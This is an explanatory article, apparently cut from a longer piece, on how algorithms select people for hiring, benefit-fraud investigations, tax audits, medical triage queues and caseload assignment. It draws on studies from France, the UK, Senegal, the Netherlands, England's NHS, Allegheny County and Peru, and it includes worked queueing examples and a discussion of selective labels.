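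Small differences in score can still matter near a cut-off. In the worst case, the 25 candidates with the better CVs all used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, to write their letters, and the other 25 all used DeepSeek V3.2. About four of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25 once the letters were included in the scoring. About two would have fallen out even if everyone had used the same writing model, so the difference in models accounted for the other two. Real applicants use a mixture of tools, so the effect would normally be smaller.

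The two studies suggest different causes. Xu and colleagues think models partly recognise their own writing. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preference to ordinary features of the text, such as how closely a letter matched the job advertisement and how readable it was. If they are right, an applicant might gain as much by editing a letter as by switching to the employer's model. However, they matched candidates to jobs by computer, and none of the candidates had applied for the job they were matched to.

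## What changes when an algorithm picks who is investigated?

Applicants lose the chance of a job when a hiring algorithm leaves them out, whereas in fraud control and tax enforcement the burden usually falls on the people the algorithm selects. An official still decides whether a flagged person owes money, but the investigation has begun by then, and it affects that person whatever the official decides.

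### What an investigation costs

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores households for risk and sends investigators to some of those with high scores. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, an account of a joint investigation with the newspaper Le Monde, reports that investigators may search a home, count the toothbrushes to guess how many people live there, question the neighbours and go through bank records. One claimant, a single mother called Juliette, had received money from her family to visit her critically ill father. A few months after he died, an investigator knocked on her door. The investigation concluded that she owed thousands of euros, to be deducted from her monthly payments.

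In the UK, DWP rechecks Universal Credit claims in a programme called Targeted Case Review. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, citing a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, reports that claimants have 14 days to prove they are entitled to the benefit, often with documents that are years old, and may lose it if they can't. Jed Meers of the Lab says that most people will turn out to have received the right amount, but only after weeks of stress. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review, and concludes that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. The interviews can show what goes wrong, but the sample is too small to show how often it happens.

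An agency may also stop paying while it investigates. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) cites parliamentary answers showing that DWP's Risk Review Team had suspended 177,638 claims by 2022 and reinstated 7,221. The team finds cases by comparing official records, not with a trained model. People whose claims were reinstated had gone without money that the department later agreed to pay. The figures don't show how many of the other claims were fraudulent, since some claimants may still have been waiting and others may have given up.

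Some people gain from an investigation. CNAF found that it owed the household money in 17% of the investigations its model started. For people who have been overpaid, selection mainly raises the chance that someone will notice.

Suppose an agency pays two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. It investigates 8% of one group and 4% of the other, choosing at random within each, and finds every error in the claims it opens. It will find 80 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Every decision is correct, yet the first group has to repay twice as often for the same rate of error. It will also look twice as error-prone to anyone who counts only the errors found, and a model trained on that count could keep selecting more of the first group for investigation.

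### Inspectors and a risk score in Senegal

Officials chose whom to investigate long before they had algorithms. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in Senegal that compared the two methods by having tax inspectors select half of the country's annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm select the other half.

Until 2018, inspectors had made all the selections themselves. They followed rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but had no formula. In an early draft, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to target enforcement at scale*, describe how they built the score:

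1. They combined each firm's tax returns with customs records, records of government payments to the firm and, in later years, reports from firms it traded with.
2. They looked for *discrepancies*, where the sources contradict each other. For example, a firm may declare less turnover than its customs records imply.
3. They looked for *anomalies*, where a firm differs from others of similar size in the same sector. An unusually low profit margin is one example.
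4. They gave each indicator a value, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results over four years.

In symbols, a firm's score is

$$S = \sum_t v_t \sum_i w_i\, x_{it}$$

where $x_{it}$ is the value of indicator $i$ in year $t$, $w_i$ is the weight of that indicator, and $v_t$ is slightly larger for recent years. The researchers set the weights by judgement. Discrepancies counted for more, because an anomaly may reflect only poor management or a bad year.

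They did not train a model, because Senegal had few digital records of past audits and because inspectors needed to understand why a firm had a high score. In an early test, a machine-learning method predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators did.

The programme covered full audits and desk audits. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can keep asking for information for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's records from the office, and the firm may never know it was audited. The inspectors submitted their choices first. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax centre by score and usually took the same number from the top. They also picked some firms at random for desk audits. A committee removed a few firms, such as those audited recently, and the inspectors had to audit the rest, whoever had picked them.

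The two methods produced very different lists. EDI (2018), the research programme that supported the study, gives figures for the 779 firms on the first year's list of desk audits:

| Who selected the firm | Firms | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm only | 284 | 95 |
| Inspectors only | 263 | 33 |
| Both | 33 | 87 |
| Random draw | 199 | 25 |

Only about one in ten of the firms the algorithm chose were also on the inspectors' list. The firms that only inspectors chose scored little higher than firms drawn at random, so someone who trusted the score would have thought the inspectors were bad at their job.

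Bachas and colleagues found that audits selected by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those selected by inspectors. The algorithm's audits were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that a machine-learning algorithm would have only moderately increased the amount of evasion detected. They think the results reflect the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

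Outside records existed for only about 28% of firms, so the score for most of the others depended largely on what the firms had declared about themselves. An inspector who has worked in one sector for years may know which firms do more business than they declare. The inspectors also chose larger firms. In the data for the 2022 draft, the firms they chose declared 53% more turnover on average than those chosen by the algorithm, which treated low declared turnover as a warning sign. If two firms hide the same share of their income, investigating the larger one brings in more tax.

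The September 2025 version of these findings gave figures of 18 percentage points and 89%, as Bachas and colleagues then summarised them. The current figures also appear in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), whose calculations World Bank staff have reproduced. The change from 89% to 47% may mostly correct which group served as the baseline. If the inspectors' audits detected 189 francs for every 100 that the algorithm's detected, the inspectors' audits found 89% more than the algorithm's, and the algorithm's found 47% less than the inspectors'.

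The inspectors' large advantage is a recent finding. The 2022 draft, which used partial records of the outcomes, found no significant difference in the amounts of evasion the two methods detected. In a 2024 summary, Brockmeyer reported that the amounts were similar and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff time. The evidence for the inspectors' advantage would be more convincing if another country repeated the experiment.

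Algorithms can do better at other tasks, even in the same country. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied how officials in Senegal value property for tax. According to the World Bank's *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity*, officials in 48 neighbourhoods of Dakar set the values themselves, while in another 48 they recorded 18 visible features of each property, such as whether it had a balcony, and an algorithm calculated the value. Knebelmann and colleagues consider algorithms promising for this task and attribute the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge, not collusion. A likely reason for the difference between tasks is that these property features can be seen from the street, while firms try to hide tax evasion.

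### Audits that never took place

The 17-point gap shows how Senegal's inspectors kept much of their influence after the algorithm took over half of the selections. They could not remove a firm from the algorithm's list, but they could leave it unaudited.

The inspectors knew which cases they or their managers had chosen, because every other case was labelled "New methods", whether the algorithm had picked it or it was selected at random. The researchers put each inspector's cases in a mixed order, and the head of the tax authority told staff to follow it, but nobody could enforce this. The inspectors' pay and promotion did not depend on which cases they took up.

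An inspector can override the algorithm by leaving an audit undone, without having to give a reason. According to Brockmeyer's 2024 summary, measurable differences between the firms could not explain why fewer of the algorithm's audits took place. The inspectors may have known something that was not in the data, for example that a firm had closed. They may also have preferred cases they had proposed themselves, or resented the new system. The tax authority's records would not show which of these was the reason.

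This also makes the 47% harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented completion rates, that inspectors carry out 60 of every 100 audits they selected and 43 of every 100 the algorithm selected, and that every completed audit detects the same amount. If the comparison counts a missing audit as zero, the algorithm's list will appear to yield 28% less, only because fewer of its audits were carried out. Inspectors might also put less effort into cases they hadn't chosen, which would lower the amounts detected further.

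The experiment therefore measures how well the algorithm's list worked when these inspectors used it, not how much evasion there was to find. A ministry deciding whether to buy such a system probably needs the first figure more, since the same inspectors will use it. To judge the algorithm itself, the tax authority would have to conceal who had selected each case, as DWP does with requests for advances. Explaining the selections may also help. In the early results, inspectors were more likely to start desk audits that came with information about the firm, though those audits did not find more.

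Benefits officials can also decline to follow up flags. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Copenhagen investigates only 13% of the cases flagged by the data-mining unit of Denmark's public benefits agency. The unit still narrows the pool, but the city then chooses which of the flagged cases to investigate. Counting flags would therefore greatly overestimate how many people are investigated because of the algorithm.

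### Who gets a high score

In Rotterdam, officials followed the ranking more directly. Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's model, its code and the list of its inputs. From 2017 until 2021, the city used the model to rank all of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by estimated risk. It investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, or about 3%.

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including their age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood, marital status, the length of their last relationship and whether they played sports. Lighthouse Reports found that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. Young single mothers were among those it ranked highest.

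Caseworkers had some unexpected influence on the ranking because some of the inputs were their own comments about people. A caseworker who noted that a woman seemed to have low self-esteem may have meant to get her help, but the note could raise her risk score.

Experts the reporters consulted thought the model performed little better than random selection. If so, the city could have drawn 1,000 names at random, found nearly as much fraud and spread the burden evenly. With a new draw each year, only about one person in a hundred would face two or more investigations in five years. A ranking based on traits that seldom change will instead keep selecting the same people. The reporters spoke to Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two who had been investigated repeatedly. The investigations had damaged her health, although none had shown that she had done anything wrong.

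CNAF's model was better at finding errors, which makes the case harder to judge. It scored more than 13 million households, covering nearly half of France's population. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* reports more than 100,000 intrusive investigations a year, and high scores led to nearly seven in ten of them. Regional offices carried out the investigations, so the cut-off probably varied by region.

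The score came from a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability. The 2014–2020 version used 33 variables. Each possible answer added or subtracted a fixed number of points, and the total, $r$, became a risk score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

A total of 0 gives a risk of 0.5. The reporters used 0.6 as an approximate cut-off, because 89% of the people the model flagged had at least that score. In their tests, a family with a stable income scored 0.33 on average, while someone who worked and received disability benefits scored 0.66. Having a low income, being young, getting divorced and having older children all raised the score.

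Near the cut-off, trivial things could matter. A person with a score of 0.52 has a total of 0.08 points. Reaching the cut-off score of 0.6 takes a total of about 0.41, so an extra 0.33 points is enough. In one of the reporters' examples, such a person crossed the cut-off because she had last emailed the agency three to four months earlier. Her score would have been lower if she had written more recently or if she had waited until the fifth month.

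CNAF trained the model on households it had investigated at random, so the higher scores can't simply reflect earlier investigators' suspicions of certain groups. The model was designed to predict overpayments of at least €600 a month lasting six months or more. About 35% of the households it flagged from 2019 onwards had to repay something, compared with about 15% of those checked at random in 2016 and 2017. The years differ, but the model seems to have found overpayments at more than twice the rate of random checks.

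A single parent on a disability benefit may also have been more likely to be overpaid. The rules for these benefits are complicated, and each change of circumstances is another chance to make a mistake. CNAF said its model was meant to sort files by complexity. Complexity would be at least as much a reason to help people fill in the forms, or to simplify the rules, as to search their homes.

Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the model was equally accurate for each group, because CNAF released no results by group. Lighthouse's example profiles also treat the variables as unrelated, although parents of teenagers, for instance, are rarely under 30. But CNAF's own figures for 2015 show that it investigated single parents at more than double the rate their numbers would suggest. CNAF's director told Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for discrimination.

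### Amsterdam's pilot and the childcare-benefits scandal

Amsterdam tried to deal with discrimination before putting a model into regular use. Its Smart Check system scored new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need closer investigation. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, but tests still showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often, so they adjusted the training data. The city abandoned the model after a 2023 pilot in which it did not clearly outperform caseworkers' own selections and its mistakes now fell disproportionately on other groups.

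Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Over more than a decade, the country's tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. Many fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An algorithm was only part of what people often describe as an algorithm scandal. From 2013, a risk model selected applications for officials to check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so foreign parents were more likely to be checked. Officials also found cases without the model. They investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of every parent who used them.

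Much of the damage came from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law until 2019. Parents who made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could lose the benefit for the entire year. Officials also labelled many of these parents as fraudsters and therefore refused them a repayment plan.

If the authority had chosen applications at random, it would have scrutinized different parents, and fewer of them would have been foreign. Parents caught out by a minor error would still have faced the same ruinous bills, because the law and the officials who applied it determined how much they owed.

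### A trial in Universal Credit reviews

DWP's Targeted Case Review programme is large, and its size doesn't depend on an algorithm. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, reports 1.15 million reviews since August 2022 and £581 million saved, or about £505 per review. The department plans to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on the programme. The Administrative Fairness Lab puts the current pace at more than a million reviews a year.

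The machine-learning model that DWP was testing in 2026 helps select claims for these reviews, and staff still decide every case it selects. IBTimes UK reports that Sarah Healey, by then the department's most senior official, described the model as a way to help staff prioritise cases. She said DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

According to the Lab, only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), from the UK's public spending watchdog, gives a similar figure of 20% for 2024–25 and reports that DWP had expected a higher one. Reviews confirm that about four in five of the claimants checked were paid correctly.

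The 21% is a useful baseline for the trial, but it measures the precision of the existing reviews, not of the new model. It would be more informative alongside the error rate in a random sample of claims. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2026) estimates that fraud and error made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26. That figure can't be compared directly with the 21%, which is a share of the claims reviewed, because far more than 8.5% of claims could be wrong if most errors are small.

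DWP could use a better model to help claimants or to find more errors. Suppose staff carry out a million reviews a year and find an error in 21% of them, and the model raises this to 30%. If the number of reviews stays the same, staff will find 300,000 errors instead of 210,000. They could also find the same 210,000 errors with 700,000 reviews, and 300,000 people would not have to search for old documents. Managers will choose between these when they set the budget, and a department with a savings target would prefer to find more errors.

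The effect on particular groups may also differ from the average. In February 2024, DWP analysed the advances model for fairness. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in who the model referred and in the outcomes. The department saw no immediate cause for concern, partly because a person makes the decision. But that person can't undo the delay a referral causes. If the model refers twice as many people from one group without finding any more fraud among them, that group will face more needless delays even if employees judge every request correctly.

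DWP blacked out the details that would show which age groups and nationalities the model referred more often. It also keeps some of the new model's criteria secret. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that DWP's previous top official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters. This is a fair argument for hiding details such as the exact level of savings that triggers a check. It is a weaker argument for hiding details about age, because claimants cannot change their age, although a gang with stolen identities could pick those that score low.

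Secrecy also makes independent checks very difficult. Currie and Spring examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud tools. The department had fully answered only seven. Outsiders needed the code that CNAF had released to learn that an email could push a French family over the cut-off.

Even a precise system can produce many investigations if the pool is large. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, receives more than a billion claims a year from doctors, hospitals and other suppliers. Since 2011, software has screened these claims for signs of fraud and passed leads to investigators. If it flagged one claim in a thousand, it would produce more than a million flags a year. No team could investigate them all closely, so someone has to combine the flags, usually by supplier, and rank them again. The cases that reach reviewers may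 therefore have passed through several selections, each with its own cut-off.

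## What does a triage queue decide?

A triage queue has no cut-off, so its order affects only how long each case waits. For a patient with a growing tumour, a long wait can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. If cases arrive faster than staff can handle them, or a legal deadline passes, the cases at the bottom may never get a decision.

### An urgent case in the wrong class

In this invented example, a clinic has one doctor, who sees one patient at a time. Patients arrive at random, and a consultation takes 10 minutes on average. Consultation lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The doctor spends 20% of her time with urgent patients and 70% with other patients, so she is busy 90% of the time.

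Suppose first that she sees patients in order of arrival. A new patient finds her busy nine times out of ten. With exponential lengths, a consultation in progress has on average another 10 minutes to run, however long it has already taken. The expected wait for the current consultation to end is therefore $W_0 = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ minutes. The new patient must then wait for everyone already in the queue. If $\rho$ is the share of time that the doctor is busy, the mean wait comes to

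$$W = \frac{W_0}{1-\rho} = \frac{9}{0.1} = 90 \text{ minutes}$$

Now suppose that she sees urgent patients first, but never interrupts a consultation. An urgent patient waits only for the current consultation and for the urgent patients already in the queue. Other patients wait for everyone ahead of them and also for any urgent patients who arrive later. If $\rho_U$ is the share of the doctor's time that urgent patients take up, the mean waits are

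$$W_{\text{urgent}} = \frac{W_0}{1-\rho_U} = \frac{9}{0.8} = 11.25 \text{ minutes}$$

$$W_{\text{other}} = \frac{W_0}{(1-\rho_U)(1-\rho)} = \frac{9}{0.8 \times 0.1} = 112.5 \text{ minutes}$$

The average wait over all patients is still 90 minutes. Each urgent patient waits 78.75 minutes less than before, and each of the others waits 22.5 minutes more, but there are 3.5 times as many of the others, so the total waiting time is unchanged. Priority only moves waiting time from some patients to others, as long as both groups need equally long consultations.

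If the system wrongly puts an urgent patient in the lower class, she waits 112.5 minutes on average, ten times as long as she should. She would have been better off with no priority system. The doctor may well recognise the emergency on first seeing the patient, but that happens only after the wait.

The next table shows what happens if the system misses one urgent patient in five, which is about the share of urgent messages that DWP's tool missed in 2024. In the last row, the system also raises two false alarms for every urgent patient it identifies.

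| How the clinic sorts patients | Mean wait in the upper class | Mean wait in the lower class | Mean wait of all urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| By order of arrival | – | – | 90 min |
| Perfectly | 11.25 min | 112.5 min | 11.25 min |
| Misses one urgent patient in five | 10.7 min | 107.1 min | 30 min |
| Also raises two false alarms per correct flag | 17.3 min | 173.1 min | 48.5 min |

Even the worst of these systems shortens the average wait for urgent patients. But its false alarms push the urgent patients it misses further back, so they wait almost twice as long as they would if patients were seen in order of arrival. A clinic that looked only at that average would conclude that the system worked.

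Staffing also affects how long a sorting mistake delays a patient. If the doctor were busy only half the time, with urgent patients still taking up 20% of the doctor's time, those patients would wait 6.25 minutes and the others 12.5. The same mistake would then delay an urgent patient by about six minutes instead of 101.

### When the queue never clears

Suppose more non-urgent patients come to the clinic, and seeing them all would take 85% of the doctor's time instead of 70%. Urgent patients take another 20%, so the total is now 105%. The increase hardly affects urgent patients, who still wait only 12.5 minutes. But the doctor has only 80% of her time left for non-urgent patients, so she falls behind by about one in 17 of them.

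If the doctor sees non-urgent patients in order of arrival, the backlog grows and everyone in it waits longer. If the clinic ranks them by a score, new arrivals keep overtaking the patients at the bottom, and some of those patients will never see her. The ranking then has the same effect as a cut-off, although nobody set one.

The clinic might not notice this in its own figures if it calculates the average wait from completed consultations, because that average leaves out the patients it never sees. It could instead measure how long people still in the queue have waited. It could also move patients up the list as they wait, which would spread the delay more evenly. But only more staff or fewer patients would stop the backlog from growing.

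### How radiologists depart from the order

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, work from queues called worklists. Most of the wait for a report can pass before anyone starts reading the scan. Health Imaging describes a study of CT scans by O'Neill and colleagues in which this delay made up more than 90% of the total wait for the lowest-priority scans and more than 60% for the highest-priority ones.

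Radiologists don't always follow the order they are given. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses and found that doctors tended to group similar scans together and to pick those they expected to finish quickly. They did so more as they gained experience. Doctors departed from the assigned order more than 42% of the time, according to Entrepreneur's *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*, which reported the findings before publication.

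The scans went to doctors' queues at random, which helped the researchers separate the effect of changing the order from differences between the scans. They found that changing the order made doctors slower. Doctors read faster when similar scans happened to follow one another, but not when they searched for similar scans themselves, probably because choosing what to read next takes time. They lost the most time when they picked the shortest scans, and experienced doctors lost less time than others.

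Press accounts put the slowdown at 13%. In an online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues report regressions in which the basic slowdown ranges from about 5 to 11% of reading time, with roughly 4% more when the doctor picks the shortest scan.

Even slowdowns this small can greatly lengthen a busy queue. If the doctor in the invented clinic spent 13% longer on 42% of her patients, she would be busy 95% of the time instead of 90%. The average wait would rise from 90 minutes to about 197, leaving aside any time saved by seeing short cases first.

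However, Health Imaging reports that the assigned order in this study was first come, first served. The study therefore shows that reordering takes time, but not that doctors are wrong to depart from a ranking by urgency. It also measured reading speed rather than patient outcomes. A radiologist who spots a likely stroke far down the list should read that scan first, even if finding it slows her down.

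Doctors can also change the order for worse reasons, such as pay. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a study of 115 radiologists who chose scans from a common pool for 62 hospitals. Low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved had shorter turnaround times, mainly because radiologists picked them up sooner. About two-thirds of all scans were labeled "stat", the second most urgent of four levels, so the label did little to help radiologists decide which to read next.

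### AI-ordered chest X-rays

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether a worklist ordered by AI helps patients (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts in England. Software called qXR analysed every X-ray and marked suspected abnormalities. On randomly chosen days, it also flagged the X-rays with suspected abnormalities in the worklist so that staff could report on them at once. Radiologists saw the marks every day, so the trial tested the effect of the order rather than of having AI.

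| Median time from X-ray to | Without AI priority | With AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report changed significantly. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but among those done within two weeks of it, the median time from X-ray to CT was also the same in both groups, at 8 days. There was no significant difference in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis.

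The 13 hours saved on the report are only about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. After the report, patients joined other queues, such as the one for a CT scan, and the trial did nothing to speed those up. English guidelines recommend a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray and allow at most 72 hours. Only 172 patients in the trial had a same-day scan, 88 with AI priority and 84 without. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests.

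They contrast this with an earlier trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), in which a radiographer reported on the X-ray immediately and could send the patient straight for a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result makes sense because patients skipped the wait for a CT scan as well as the wait for the X-ray report.

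LungIMPACT included 558 people with lung cancer, enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the earlier trial, but not a modest one. The data are compatible with anything from a 17% shorter to a 16% longer time to diagnosis.

The study's design may also account for part of the 13-hour saving. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from days with and without AI priority must often have been waiting at the same time. A flagged X-ray from Tuesday could then overtake an unflagged one from Monday, and the delay to Monday's X-rays would exaggerate the Tuesday group's advantage.

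A faster report can be welcome even if it doesn't bring treatment forward. In the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, Paula Chadwick of the Roy Castle Lung Cancer Foundation, a charity, says that getting X-ray results sooner reduces anxiety. Most people who have a chest X-ray do not have cancer, so for them the wait for the report may be the main harm.

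The software found nothing abnormal in the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people with cancer, so about one in ten would not have moved up the list. Radiologists noticed an abnormality in 22 of these 55 people. Their median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had found something, but this difference could be due to chance.

Another 53 people with cancer had X-rays that the software marked as abnormal and the radiologist reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days. A place at the top of the list could not help them much once the radiologist had found nothing wrong. But the software may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the radiologist definitely made a mistake.

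Radiologists had good reason not to accept every mark. The software and the report disagreed on about 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750 cases that did need action, but that total appears to include 1,756 that nobody reviewed.)

### Scores at a child-welfare hotline

The hotline in Allegheny County has no queue of this kind, because a call worker considers every referral. But the county can investigate only a limited number of families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that workers sent about 45% of referrals for investigation both before and after the county introduced its risk score in August 2016. The score therefore affected which families the county investigated rather than how many.

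Workers see what the caller said, hundreds of items of official data about the family, and a score from 1 to 20. This is the highest score that either of two models gives to any child in the family. One model estimates the probability that a child will go into care outside the home, and the other estimates the probability of another referral.

Referrals with a placement score of 18 or more are labelled "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. The label makes an investigation the default, but despite its name, staff investigated only 66% of the referrals that had it. The default still seems to have increased investigations. Among referrals that met the threshold when the researchers recalculated the scores, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

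*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses a software fault to study what workers do when a score is wrong, which is rarely possible. Some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's real history, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off.

Workers investigated some referrals more often than others with the same displayed score, so they were not simply following the score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate referrals that should have had the mandatory label when the displayed score was much too low as when it was not.

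Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the referrals mistakenly given the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all referrals with that label and 45% of referrals overall, so the error may have led to some needless investigations.

The "correct" score is only what the model would have calculated from the right data, and it could still be a poor guide to a child's safety. But social workers' later decisions support the call workers' judgement. After visiting families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, and to 15% of the others.

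The workers could correct the scores partly because they had the family's original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and staff who joined later might rely on it more. The data cover only the tool's first 17 months, ending in December 2017.

Most importantly, Allegheny's call workers dealt with every referral, including those with low scores. In a triage queue, a score that is too low keeps the case away from the person who could spot the mistake. The doctor in the invented clinic might be as good as the call workers at recognising an emergency, but she cannot recognise one until the patient reaches her.

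### Case lists and deadlines in Peru

At OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, a case that waits too long can end without a decision. Once the agency charges a firm, it has nine months to finish the procedure, which it can extend by up to three months. After that, the procedure expires and the agency must archive it. The firm may then avoid a fine even though no official has cleared it.

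In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and tried using an algorithm to draw up its legal analysts' case lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this in an experiment with 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. They randomly assigned 56 analysts to lists from the algorithm and 39 to lists from their managers. The algorithm worked in four steps:

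1. It divided the cases in each economic sector at random among that sector's analysts, as evenly as possible, and put the cases closest to their legal time limit first.
2. It chose the most valuable set of cases that each analyst could finish in the time available.
3. It scheduled a start and end date for each stage of every chosen case.
4. It repeated this for 100 random divisions, and the agency used the one with the most cases due to finish by 31 December 2023.

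The algorithm therefore assigned cases to workers as well as ordering them, so the experiment tested more than a triage queue.

Analysts with the algorithm's lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by 31 December. The overall completion rate was 40.4%. The paper also gives this figure as the rate for managers' lists, but its tables show 44.1% for those and 37.8% for the algorithm's. The evidence is only suggestive. The estimated difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, and without adjustment for case and analyst characteristics it falls to 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5.

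The loss probably came less from the order of the cases than from which analysts got which cases. Analysts started cases about equally soon after assignment on both kinds of list. But managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm divided cases at random. When managers assigned cases, those on an experienced analyst's list were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those on another analyst's list. With the algorithm, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant.

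Ferreira and Cermeño León think this mismatch explains much of the loss. Managers may have known things about their staff that were not in the data, much as Senegal's tax inspectors seem to have known things about firms. The algorithm's disadvantage does appear larger for complex cases, but that result is also statistically weak. The results don't directly show that experienced analysts finish complex cases faster. Managers in the experiment also had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, so they may have taken more care over each decision.

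The experiment also tested a milder intervention, in which analysts saw suggested completion dates for some randomly chosen cases and were free to ignore them. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, with a standard error of 2.4. When the researchers compared cases handled by the same analyst, the gain was 5.3 points on managers' lists and 0.5 on the algorithm's, but this difference could be due to chance. Some of the gain may also have come from analysts putting off cases without dates to meet the dates on the others.

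The 31 December deadline was the agency's own target. Only about 15% of the cases had a legal time limit that fell before the end of the year, so the experiment shows how many cases ran late, not how many firms escaped a decision. Ferreira and Cermeño León compared managers with an algorithm that replaced them. They did not test an algorithm that proposes a list and lets a manager move a difficult case to someone better able to handle it.

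## What can be known about the cases no one looked at?

A clinic can count how long a patient at the bottom of a triage queue has waited, because she is still on the list. When a benefits claim falls below a fraud cut-off, the only record of how it was screened is a score. In the invented benefits agency, staff reviewed 400 of 10,000 claims and, by assumption, 400 of the other 9,600 contained an error, but a real agency would not know how many of its unreviewed claims did.

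### Mistakes that surface and mistakes that don't

When the algorithm flags a sound claim, a caseworker checks it and records that nothing was wrong, but an error in a claim it doesn't flag usually stays hidden unless the claimant complains. The invented agency's files would therefore show 300 false alarms and none of the 400 missed errors. Managers who try to reduce the mistakes they can see will raise the cut-off, and staff will miss even more errors.

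Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" for this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A *label* is the known outcome of a case. In their bail example, the defendants judges release are not a random sample, so a model that predicts well for them may do badly for those who are not released.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. When an AI system would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, D'Amour could look up whether the person had repaid. But when the system would have approved someone whom the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company therefore had no direct evidence on whether it could safely lend to more people.

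### Guessing from similar cases

A researcher can assume that unselected cases would have turned out like selected ones with the same recorded features. This fails if whoever made the selection knew something that isn't in the data. For example, two defendants may have identical records, but a judge jails one because of how he behaves in court. If the judge is right about him, the other defendant's good conduct after release will make the jailed man look safer than he is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this hidden information produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

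Sometimes there are no similar cases to learn from. Standard corrections work only if every case had some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is seldom realistic, because cases that people find easy to dismiss never get a label.

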